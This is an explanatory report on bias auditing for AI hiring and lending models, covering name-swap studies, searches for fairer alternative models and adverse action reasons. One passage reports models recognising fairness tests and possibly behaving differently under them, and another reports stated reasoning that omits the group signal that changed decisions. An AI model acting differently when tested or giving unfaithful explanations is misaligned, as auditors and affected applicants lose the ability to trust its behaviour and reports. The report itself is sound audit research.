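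The study collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and tested 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. After correction for the number of tests, scores differed consistently by name group in four combinations, all in hiring. Applications with white men's names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. Requests for information did not differ significantly between groups.

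One of the 34 combinations failed the four-fifths rule. Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of candidates with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. But this result comes from 24 invented profiles, which don't represent any employer's applicants. The hiring test also had only a 66% chance of detecting a shift half as large as the model's typical run-to-run variation.

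The paper describes the benchmark as "a pre-deployment screen, not a compliance audit". An audit would calculate impact ratios from the firm's real applicants. The benchmark is still an inexpensive first check, at about $2.20 for a full run on the cheapest Anthropic model tested.

### Checking individual decisions

An impact ratio doesn't tell a reviewer which rejected applicants to reconsider. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies the matched comparison to each real decision. For every applicant, the tool calculates:

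shift = original score − score with protected characteristics set to the advantaged group's values

A negative shift means those characteristics lowered the score. If the second score crosses the cut-off and the first doesn't, the tool flags the decision.

Barach tested this on a conventional model trained on the Adult census data, treating a prediction of high income as a decision to advance a job candidate. The model's inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over 40. Changing these inputs reversed 8.0% of decisions, including 0.9% in which a rejected person would have advanced. Ranking people by the size of the shift identified the reversed decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for ranking by group membership. The top 5% of the list contained 55% of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% when reviewers selected people by group.

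The high AUC partly results from the study's design, which uses the same two scores to calculate the shift and to define a reversed decision. A tool that has both scores can list every rejection that would have changed, without ranking applicants.

The explanations are also incomplete. One rejected woman scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3, about 38 points more, with the advantaged group's values. The contributions listed for her sex, age and race add up to only 21.5 points because they come from a simplified copy of the model.

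Reversing all the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8. Education and working hours also differed between men and women, and the test left them unchanged. In practice, the method is useful for giving a reviewer individual cases to examine. Barach did not test it on a language model, where a tool would have to rewrite each applicant's documents instead of changing a few fields.

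### Which groups language models favor

In the tests by Gao and colleagues, every model released since 2024 either favored Black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points, or showed no significant racial gap. Most also favored women, by up to 5.8 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same preference for women in five models that evaluated Japanese résumés.

An employer can't treat such a gap as harmless, since Title VII protects white and male applicants too.

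Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less difference between groups in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used AgentFairBench profiles in 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points. The result is less conclusive for ranked loan applicants, because that test could not rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

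*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in the opposite direction in mortgage lending. It tested four small open models on two versions of each of 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied. One version described the original neighborhood, where many residents belonged to a minority group. The other replaced that neighborhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. For applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions.

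The prompt in that study stated the neighborhood's minority share outright, which a lender could simply leave out. It also contained no credit score, so the models had little else to go on. The study therefore doesn't tell us how a larger model with a complete loan file would behave. But Llama 3.1 8B also appears in two of the hiring studies, and its results show how much depends on the test:

| Study | What changed | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
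|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name on a job application | Advanced Black names 3.0 points more often |
| Morla and colleagues | Name on a job profile | Scored white men's names lowest with one of five prompts; no significant difference with the other four |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighborhood on a mortgage application | Denied minority-neighborhood versions 12 points more often on average |

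An employer or lender that relied on any one of these results could reach the wrong conclusion about its own use of the model.

### How the prompt and model version change the result

Tests with short prompts can miss a gap that appears in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no racial gap with simple hiring prompts that told the models not to discriminate. They then added an employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

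Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The diversity language in Meta's description was a suspected cause, but deleting it made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4's written reasoning never cited race or sex in the 63 examined résumés where its decision changed with the group signal.

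This limits how much the results of Vohra and Ravikiran, who used minimal prompts, can reassure an employer. The newer models they tested may no longer have the problem, or the test may have been too simple to reveal it.

Instructing a model to avoid bias does not reliably reduce it. In the mortgage study, telling the models to ignore neighborhood demographics cut Llama 3.1 8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 4.1 to 4.6.

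The format of the test also matters. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four candidates who were identical except for names signaling different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. When asked what the requests were for, the models described both kinds as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. Such an obvious test can't distinguish a fair model from one that recognizes the test, so Vohra and Ravikiran also mixed candidates of different quality to disguise it.

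In the disguised rankings, the first candidate listed gained about 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any difference between groups. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) repeats each two-candidate comparison in reverse order to deal with this.

A new model version can also change the result. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the 2023 model favored white names by 2.1 points, a 2024 model favored Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. An employer should test the matched pairs with its own job postings and instructions, and repeat the test whenever its vendor changes the model.

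### What a change of name leaves out

Besides race and sex, a name can suggest social class, and a first name can also suggest age because first names go in and out of fashion. When Morla and colleagues asked two models about the Hispanic names in AgentFairBench, one judged them foreign-born 70% of the time and the other every time. A gap in results for those names could therefore reflect assumptions about immigration rather than ethnicity.

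Some models may change their scores when any name is present. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores when a surname was included, whether it was elite, common or rare. Adding a copy of the application without a name would help a tool distinguish this effect from a difference between groups.

Testing with a single group signal is not enough to clear a model. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that models inferred that a user was Black much more often from some signals than from others. If a model's output does not change with a name, the model may not have associated that name with a group.

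Changing or removing an applicant's name also leaves other clues to race in the application. Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership in a college alumni network. The models they tested favored graduates of two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were reacting to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

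Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had one language model suggest details to change that a human tester might overlook, then tested their effect on seven other models. Two Gemma models from Google approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3 to 4 percentage points more often than informal ones. Three models favored applicants who appeared proficient in English, which could put some immigrants at a disadvantage. A test that changed only names would miss both effects.

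Automated edits can introduce errors. A quality check rejected 42% of the proposed details because they risked changing something besides the group signal. A person should therefore read a sample of the pairs before anyone relies on the measured gap between groups.

Even a careful comparison of decisions can miss a problem if the employer uses the model to summarize résumés for a recruiter. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly a million such summaries and found that the facts stayed largely the same when the name changed. The evaluative wording varied slightly, mostly in extreme cases, so a tool that compares only average ratings might not detect the difference.

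Matched applications can also test for bias by age and disability, which receive less attention than race and sex. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) included both, along with language and place of residence, in a test of résumé ranking developed largely by staff at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup. They added unqualified candidates to check whether a group signal could wrongly promote someone as well as hold someone back. Their tool labels each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail", and even résumés with no group signal got a borderline result.

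## Searching for an equally useful model with a smaller disparity

Earlier checks can show that a bank's personal-loan model has a low impact ratio and suggest which inputs contribute to it. The bank then needs to know whether it could use a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity. This question is the third step of a disparate impact case in court. Software can do most of the search by training other models and comparing them with the current one, but someone has to decide how much accuracy the bank may give up.

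### Why a better model often exists

Two models can each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants but misjudge different people. If the first model mostly errs by rejecting Black applicants who would have repaid, and the second spreads its errors evenly, the second will have a higher impact ratio and the same accuracy. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that it can come from arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed (the number that sets a computer's "random" choices).

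A lender might reply that a gap is unavoidable because the groups repay at different rates. To check this, Laufer and colleagues define a model's usefulness as:

usefulness = share of good borrowers approved − c × share of defaulters approved

Here c is the weight the lender puts on approving defaulters. In principle, a model with equal approval rates can match the current model if the current model's usefulness is no higher than:

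1 − (the smaller of n₁ ÷ n₊ and c × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (difference in repayment rates)

The group that repays more often has n₁ applicants and the other has n₂. Across both groups, n₊ applicants would repay and n₋ would default.

In the earlier pool, 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B would repay. With c at 1, the limit is 1 − (100 ÷ 140) × 0.2, or 0.857. A lender would reach that usefulness by approving 60 good borrowers from each group and no defaulters. Real credit models are much less accurate. One of Black and colleagues' interviewees gave 0.5 as an example of a model's KS statistic, which is the model's largest difference between the two shares in the usefulness formula.

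Different repayment rates therefore don't justify a gap by themselves. However, the calculation assumes the lender already knows who would repay when it chooses borrowers, so it doesn't show that anyone could build the fairer model from income and payment history.

### Four ways to search

One way to search is to drop one input at a time. The tool removes each input in turn, retrains the model as in proxy screening, and records the accuracy and impact ratio each time. Most of the lenders' staff and advisers who discussed search methods with Black and colleagues named this as their main method. It is easy to explain but often changes little, as the Federal Reserve Board found.

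A tool can search by training hundreds or thousands of models with different settings, random seeds or combinations of inputs. It discards those that are too inaccurate and picks the one with the smallest disparity from the rest. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) also proposes searching across different types of model, using mortgage lending as its example.

**Adding a disparity penalty.** Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. The tool can instead minimize:

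prediction error + w × disparity

When w is zero, this is ordinary training. Raising w narrows the gap but lowers accuracy, so the tool usually tries several values.

**Adversarial training** uses a second model to predict each borrower's group from the lending model's scores. It then adjusts the lending model's weights so that the scores predict repayment well but make the second model's predictions less accurate. These two steps repeat many times.

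These methods differ in when they use data on race or sex, which matters because many lenders fear that using it in training would itself be disparate treatment.

| Method | Group data in training | Group data in selection |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping one input | No | Yes |
| Training many candidates | No | Yes |
| Disparity penalty | Yes | Yes, to choose w |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes, to compare versions |

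None of the four requires a new applicant's race or sex to produce a score. A reviewer who removes ZIP code without testing its effect uses no group data at either stage, and so can't tell whether the disparity has shrunk.

Training and selection can be hard to tell apart. Black and colleagues report that one lender gave its developers an automatic estimate of each model's disparity without showing them anyone's race. The lender also limited how often they could run the estimate, because a developer who ran it 150 times could use the results as an indirect source of demographic data.

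### How much retraining can achieve

Laufer and colleagues tested the simplest version of the second method. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions that differed only in the random seed or the sample of training records. They drew 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of data, and measured its performance on a third set. They repeated the draw 2,000 times. The table shows the results for the Adult census data, where the models predict high income. The changes are relative to the average of the 100 versions.

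| Model | What varied | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in usefulness | Chosen version had the smallest gap on the third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Sample | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% of draws |
| Logistic regression | Sample | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Sample | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest | Seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

The random forests, which average many decision trees, became slightly fairer and slightly more useful. Logistic regression became fairer but somewhat less useful. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the initial gap was tiny, no reduction was statistically significant.

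The last column matters for a lender that keeps records of its search. With random forests, the search usually did not select the version that turned out to have the smallest gap. A plaintiff could later find that version in the lender's files, so Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing firms merely for considering and rejecting such a version.

### Searching by optimization

Retraining tries a sample of the possible models. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs to score an applicant, a tool can search every possibility. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, set up the problem this way:

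minimize the gap between groups, subject to

- false negative rate ≤ the current model's rate
- false positive rate ≤ the current model's rate

The false negative rate is the share of good borrowers the model rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves. The method limits both because they affect profit differently. If a default costs three times what a good loan earns, the lender should approve only people with at least a 75% chance of repaying. A model with the same overall accuracy could lose money if it rejected fewer good borrowers but approved more defaulters.

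The software repeatedly rules out sets of weights that can't beat the best model so far. It reports the best model found and a lower limit on the gap that any linear model could achieve. When the best model's gap equals that limit, no linear model can have a smaller gap on those data. The search uses group data directly, to calculate the gap it minimizes.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 searches, using three public datasets, two types of current model and three sets of lending conditions. Every search found a model with a smaller gap. In 14 of them, the software also proved, often within minutes, that the model it found was the best linear one. In one of the other four, it reached its one-hour limit after cutting a gap in false negative rates from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. That search compared people with short credit files to everyone else because the dataset had no protected class.

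The gap also shrank on new data in 15 of the 18 cases. In the credit-file example it fell from 10.2 to 2.3 points, but both error rates were about a point higher than the current model's, so the alternative no longer met the business limits used in the search.

### Choosing among five candidates

In this invented example, the bank's search produces five candidate models. All the models approve the same share of applicants, so that no candidate can improve its impact ratio just by approving more people.

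| Model | How it differs | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | | 0.800 | 0.72 |
| A | New random seed | 0.801 | 0.74 |
| B | Without months at current address | 0.796 | 0.77 |
| C | Fewer inputs and new settings | 0.793 | 0.81 |
| D | Disparity penalty | 0.786 | 0.86 |
| E | Adversarial training | 0.781 | 0.91 |

The bank picks the highest impact ratio among the models that are accurate enough:

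| Allowed loss of AUC | Lowest acceptable AUC | Choice | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | A | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.792 | C | 0.81 |
| 2% | 0.784 | D | 0.86 |

If the bank's lawyers reject any model that used group data in training, the bank can't use D or E and would also choose C at 2%.

The bank has to specify whether the loss it will accept is a percentage of the current AUC or a number of percentage points. Lenders often accept a loss of one or two percentage points, according to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025). Two points would put the lowest acceptable AUC at 0.780, so the bank would choose E instead of D. A small percentage can also understate the loss, because random guessing already has an AUC of 0.5. A drop of 0.016 is 2% of the current model's AUC of 0.800, but more than 5% of its advantage over guessing. The bank should therefore estimate what each candidate would cost in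 defaults and lost interest.

### The dispute over Upstart's model

Few searches of this kind on real lending models have been described publicly. One, on Upstart's model, ended in disagreement about how much accuracy to give up. The model's many inputs include information about applicants' education. In 2020, two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that using this information could harm communities of color. The groups and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

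Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found an impact ratio for Black applicants below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for seeking alternative models. The monitor tried many combinations of inputs and settings and focused on two of the resulting models.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score compared with the current model | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
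| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Monitor's view | Likely viable | Not recommended |

The last two numerical rows assume the current model predicts repayment perfectly, which it doesn't. The monitor also checked that an alternative didn't create a new disparity for another group or significantly worsen an existing one.

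Upstart's error score, which is confidential, covers both default and early repayment. To calculate it, Upstart splits past loans into parts, tests the model on each part after training it on the others, and averages the results. Using the results from five parts, the monitor estimated that the average had a standard error of 10 points, meaning a new average would fall within 10 points of the old one about 68% of the time. The monitor argued that Upstart had implicitly accepted any performance in that range when it adopted its model, so an alternative in the same range should also be acceptable.

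Upstart instead measured the difference between the two models on the same loans. An invented example shows why the two methods disagree:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 180 | 200 | 220 | 190 | 210 | 200 | 7 |
| Alternative | 185 | 204 | 226 | 195 | 215 | 205 | 7 |
| Difference | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.3 |

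The alternative passes the monitor's test because its average is within 7 points of the current model's. But it does worse than the current model on every part, and Upstart's method detects this by removing the variation that affects both models.

Upstart's method is better for deciding whether one model is more accurate than another, but neither it nor the monitor's range measures whether the difference matters to the business, which was the monitor's main concern. The range depends on the amount of testing. The monitor calculated that using 15 results instead of five would reduce it from 10 points to about 5, and with enough data almost no alternative would qualify. Upstart typically wants a gain of at least 1 point before it replaces a model, because updates cost money. By that standard, it could reasonably object to losing 4.8 points.

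The monitor did have some evidence that such losses can shrink once a model is in use. In a separate experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. But the monitor had used data from as late as 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so this wasn't a clean test on future loans.

The monitor's strongest argument was against refusing any loss of accuracy. Training makes the current model as good as possible on one accuracy measure, so an alternative will usually score slightly worse on it. The monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), warns that a lender that accepts no loss would rarely adopt an alternative, and that its testing could become "window-dressing".

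Upstart never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2, because it had updated its own model before the monitor finished. It adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search whenever an impact ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed an adversarial method, which it planned to use mainly for ratios below 0.80, and said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially. Relman Colfax did not verify the method or that claim. The dispute over accuracy was still unresolved when the monitorship ended.

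### The argument for a duty to search

Rejected applicants can rarely run a search like this because they don't have the lender's model or data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore argues that the law should require lenders, employers and housing providers to make a reasonable search themselves. Its reason is that a firm can't call its model "necessary" if it could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity through reasonable effort.

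Past agency practice gives this argument some support. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, bank regulators have described an acceptable alternative sometimes as "equally effective" and sometimes as "approximately equally effective". In its cases against the car lenders Honda and Toyota, the CFPB proposed alternatives to their policies on dealers' interest-rate markups, even though each alternative would have cost the lenders some revenue.

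The main difficulty with requiring a search is that the third step puts the burden on the person who sues. Under Title VII, that person must also show that the employer refused the alternative, which is hard to reconcile with making the employer look for one first. In lending, much of the support for a duty to search came from agencies that have since changed their position, so the argument is now stronger for mortgages, or under state law, than for personal loans under federal law. Court decisions offer little guidance because, as Gillis and colleagues note, fair lending cases rarely reach the third step.

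### What a search can certify

A successful search produces a model that other people can test, but good results on existing data aren't enough. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves only those who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. Their definition therefore requires a reasonable projection that the alternative will be at least as accurate and have a significantly smaller disparity on future applicants. This projection is easiest to judge when both models are of the same type and the tool has held back data that it didn't use for training or selection.

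Two models may look identical before launch, but a year of real applications may then show that the one the lender rejected would have had a smaller disparity. That is a good reason to switch models, but it doesn't show that the lender chose badly. Laufer and colleagues would therefore judge the original choice by the data available at the time. A tool should save those data with the result.

An unsuccessful search does not by itself prove that no better model exists. Laufer and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. They also show that a lender with complete information about its applicants could efficiently get very close to the smallest possible disparity. But real lenders have only a sample, and they don't know whether the people they rejected would have repaid. *Identification and Inference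 for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for whether a better model exists, using limited data. Like any such test, it can miss a better model when there is too little data.

The optimization method can determine whether an equally useful model with a smaller disparity exists, but only within a restricted set of models. When the current model was a random forest trained on the German credit data, Gillis and colleagues concluded that no linear model could reduce the gap without changing the balance between the two kinds of error, though another random forest might have done so.

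A tool can therefore truthfully print either of these statements after an unsuccessful search:

- "None of 3,000 retrained models with an AUC of at least 0.792 had an impact ratio above 0.72."
- "No linear model using these 30 inputs has a smaller gap on these 20,000 applications within the stated error limits."

Neither statement covers a model with different inputs. Federal guidance from 1994, which Gillis and colleagues cite, dealt with lenders that judged applicants by gross income. This can disadvantage older people because more of their income may be tax-free. The alternative was to count nontaxable income at a higher value, which a tool that only retrained the model on gross income would not have found.

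## Generating and testing the reasons given to rejected applicants

Whichever model the bank chooses, it must give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the rejection, called adverse action reasons. Software can calculate these for any model and check that each stated reason lowered the applicant's score. But reasonable methods often produce different lists for the same person, and the federal rules accept more than one method.

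### What a lender must send and when

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it makes a counteroffer that the applicant doesn't take up, it has 90 days from the counteroffer to send the rejection notice.

For a consumer loan, the notice must be in writing and must either give the reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to reply. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally. Business applicants with more than $1 million in revenue get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

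Two common phrases are not specific enough: that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards, and that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, has more detailed rules for scoring models:

- The reasons must be factors that the model actually scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with credit. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
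- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The last example fits the personal-loan model, which uses months at the current address. The 2026 changes to Regulation B left these rules in place.

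If a lender uses both a model and a loan officer, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If an officer reviews an application because its score was middling and then rejects it, the reasons must come from both stages. If a fixed rule causes the rejection, the notice must name the factor that triggered the rule, such as a recent bankruptcy.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit report to disclose this, along with any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered that score. The lender may have to list a fifth if the number of recent credit inquiries is also a key factor. These factors explain the credit score, not the lender's decision, so listing them doesn't satisfy ECOA. If an applicant's income was too low for the lender's model, the notice must list income as a reason, even if the key factors behind the credit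 score are all about credit cards.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to explain. In a second circular, 2023-03, the bureau stated that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons on its sample forms when those reasons did not match the real ones, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reported.

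Neither circular still stands. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025.

This has limited legal effect because the circulars only interpreted a regulation that is still in force. The commentary requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, with no exception for complex models. The sample forms, which CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces, are also still part of the regulation. The appendix warns lenders not to tick the closest listed reason when the real one is missing. A lender that can't explain its model's decisions therefore has the same legal problem as before, although the bureau may now be less likely to pursue it.

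### Points lost against a reference applicant

The oldest method suits a scorecard, which gives the applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose the bank's model is a scorecard with six factors, and an applicant scores 580, which is 40 points below the cut-off. To decide which factors were low, the tool needs something to compare them with:

points lost = reference average for the factor − applicant's points for the factor

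The commentary allows a rejected applicant to be compared either with applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off or with all applicants. The table shows both comparisons for the same person, using invented numbers.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above cut-off | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 110 | 113 | 3 | 125 | 15 |
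| Existing debts | 92 | 108 | 16 | 106 | 14 |
| Missed payments | 146 | 144 | −2 | 153 | 7 |
| Months at current address | 48 | 61 | 13 | 58 | 10 |
| Age of oldest account | 80 | 90 | 10 | 89 | 9 |
| Recent credit applications | 104 | 109 | 5 | 109 | 5 |
| Total | 580 | 625 | 45 | 640 | 60 |

When the applicant is compared with people who barely passed, the top four reasons for rejection are existing debts, months at current address, age of oldest account and recent credit applications. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, they are income, existing debts, months at current address and age of oldest account. Income, the main reason on the second list, is missing from the first.

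To explain a rejection, the bank may look at what separated the applicant from people who barely qualified for a loan, or from the typical applicant. These are different questions, even though the model, the applicant and the score are the same. The first seems more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time.

### Shapley values for complex models

A scorecard adds up the points for each factor separately, whereas in most machine-learning models the effect of one input depends on the others. High debts might lower the score by 20 points for an applicant with a clean record but by 60 for someone with missed payments.

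In lending, Shapley values divide the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the model's inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players.

The tool starts with a reference applicant and switches the inputs, one at a time, to the real applicant's values. It records how much the score moves at each switch. Since the order matters, it averages over every possible order. In this example, the model has two inputs:

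| Inputs taken from the real applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 660 |
| Debts only | 640 |
| Missed payments only | 650 |
| Both | 590 |

If the tool switches debts first, debts lower the score by 20 points and missed payments lower it by 50. If it switches missed payments first, missed payments lower it by 10 and debts by 60. The averages are 40 points for debts and 30 for missed payments, which add up to the full drop of 70.

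For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. On a scorecard with all applicants as the reference, the formula gives the negative of the points lost in the last column of the earlier table.

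A model with 30 inputs has about a billion possible combinations of inputs. Fast exact methods exist for models built from decision trees, but for other models the tool usually samples the combinations at random, so two runs can rank reasons of nearly equal weight differently.

Someone also has to decide how to fill in the inputs outside S. They can draw the values from the whole applicant pool, regardless of the applicant's other values, but this creates impossible combinations, such as a two-year-old credit history with five years of card payments. They can also draw the values only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs in S.

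The second option is more realistic but can attribute part of a score to an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model scores missed payments but ignores late fees, and the two always rise and fall together. Knowing the late fees then reveals the missed payments, so the formula divides the effect on the score equally between them. The bank might list late fees as a reason for rejection, which the commentary forbids because the model never scored them. The first option is therefore safer for adverse action notices.

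### The smallest change that leads to approval

A third method looks for the nearest version of the applicant whom the model would approve. The tool minimizes:

distance = sum over inputs of |new value − old value| ÷ scale of that input

subject to a new score of at least 620. It usually also excludes changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger or undoing a missed payment.

Which change counts as smaller depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the applicant with 580 points earns $41,000 and owes $24,000, and could pass either by earning $65,000 or by owing $15,000. In percentage terms, income would have to rise by 59% or debts fall by 38%, so the change in debts is smaller. But a tool might divide each change by how widely that input varies among applicants. If the spread is $20,000 for income and $6,000 for debts, the results are 1.2 and 1.5, so the change in income is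 smaller.

Telling applicants the smallest changes that would have led to approval gives them something to act on, which a list of points lost may not do. This method fits Regulation B less well, because the rule requires lenders to state why they rejected the applicant, and the easiest thing to change may not be what counted most. The commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those from either of its two reference methods. A bank that uses Shapley values or smallest changes should therefore run one of the reference methods on the same rejections and record how often the lists of reasons match.

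### Tests a tool can run on the reasons

Once the bank has a method, a tool can test its notices in bulk.

| Question | How the tool checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the stated factor enter the model? | Compares the reason with the inputs of the model version that made the decision | The notice cites time in current job, which the model doesn't use |
| Did it lower this score? | Resets the input to the reference value and rescores the applicant | The notice cites missed payments, on which the applicant did better than the reference |
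| Would changing the stated factors change the outcome? | Resets all of them together and rescores | The applicant would still fail |
| Does each reason code match the right input? | Submits invented applicants who are normal except for one very bad input | An applicant with huge debts gets the code for low income |
| Is the wording a catch-all? | Searches for phrases such as "internal policy" and counts how often each code appears | One vague code appears on 80% of notices |
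| Do the reasons come from the right stage? | Compares the notice with the decision log | A bankruptcy rule rejected the applicant, but the notice lists score factors |

The tool can also use the dates on file to check whether the bank met its deadlines. Another simple check covers the code "incomplete application", which the bank can't use if it had enough information to make a decision and made one.

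In the third test, if the bank sets the applicant's first three factors (existing debts, address and oldest account) to the averages just above the cut-off, the score rises by 39 points to 619 and the applicant still fails. Adding the fourth factor brings it to 624, which passes. This supports printing four reasons here. But Regulation B doesn't guarantee approval to anyone who fixes the listed problems, so someone who scores 400 might fail this test even if the notice is entirely accurate.

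When several inputs measure nearly the same thing, the top reason code can depend on whether the bank groups them. Suppose three inputs about card balances lower an applicant's score by 9, 8 and 7 points, and income lowers it by 15. If the bank ranks each input separately, income comes first. If it groups the card inputs under one code, they lower the score by 24 points and card debt comes first. The tool should apply the same grouping to every applicant, and a person should approve the grouping before launch.

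The tool can test whether the reasons are stable by changing the inputs slightly, such as adding $100 to income, and counting how often the top four reasons change. In the scorecard example, recent credit applications rank fourth, only two points ahead of income, so a small change could move income into the top four instead. The tool can also retrain the model on new samples of past loans and compare the reasons again, because equally accurate models can reject the same person for different reasons.

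The notice only has to describe the model that made the decision, so a change in the reasons after retraining isn't itself a violation, but it can lead to one. An applicant may ask for reasons up to 60 days after the notice, and the bank then has 30 days to reply, by which time it may have replaced the model. Reasons calculated with the new version may be wrong, so the bank should calculate and save the reasons on the day of the decision, along with the model version and the reference averages.

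### How well explanation methods agree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists, then compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including German credit records. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most. When shown conflicting explanations, many data scientists chose between them by personal rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

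One of their measures is feature agreement, the share of the top reasons that two lists have in common. Rank agreement counts only reasons that are in the same place on both lists. The two lists for the scorecard applicant share three of their four reasons, so feature agreement is 75%. No reason is in the same place on both, so rank agreement is zero. A vendor could report either number, and 75% sounds much better. Feature agreement is more relevant for a notice that lists reasons in no particular order.

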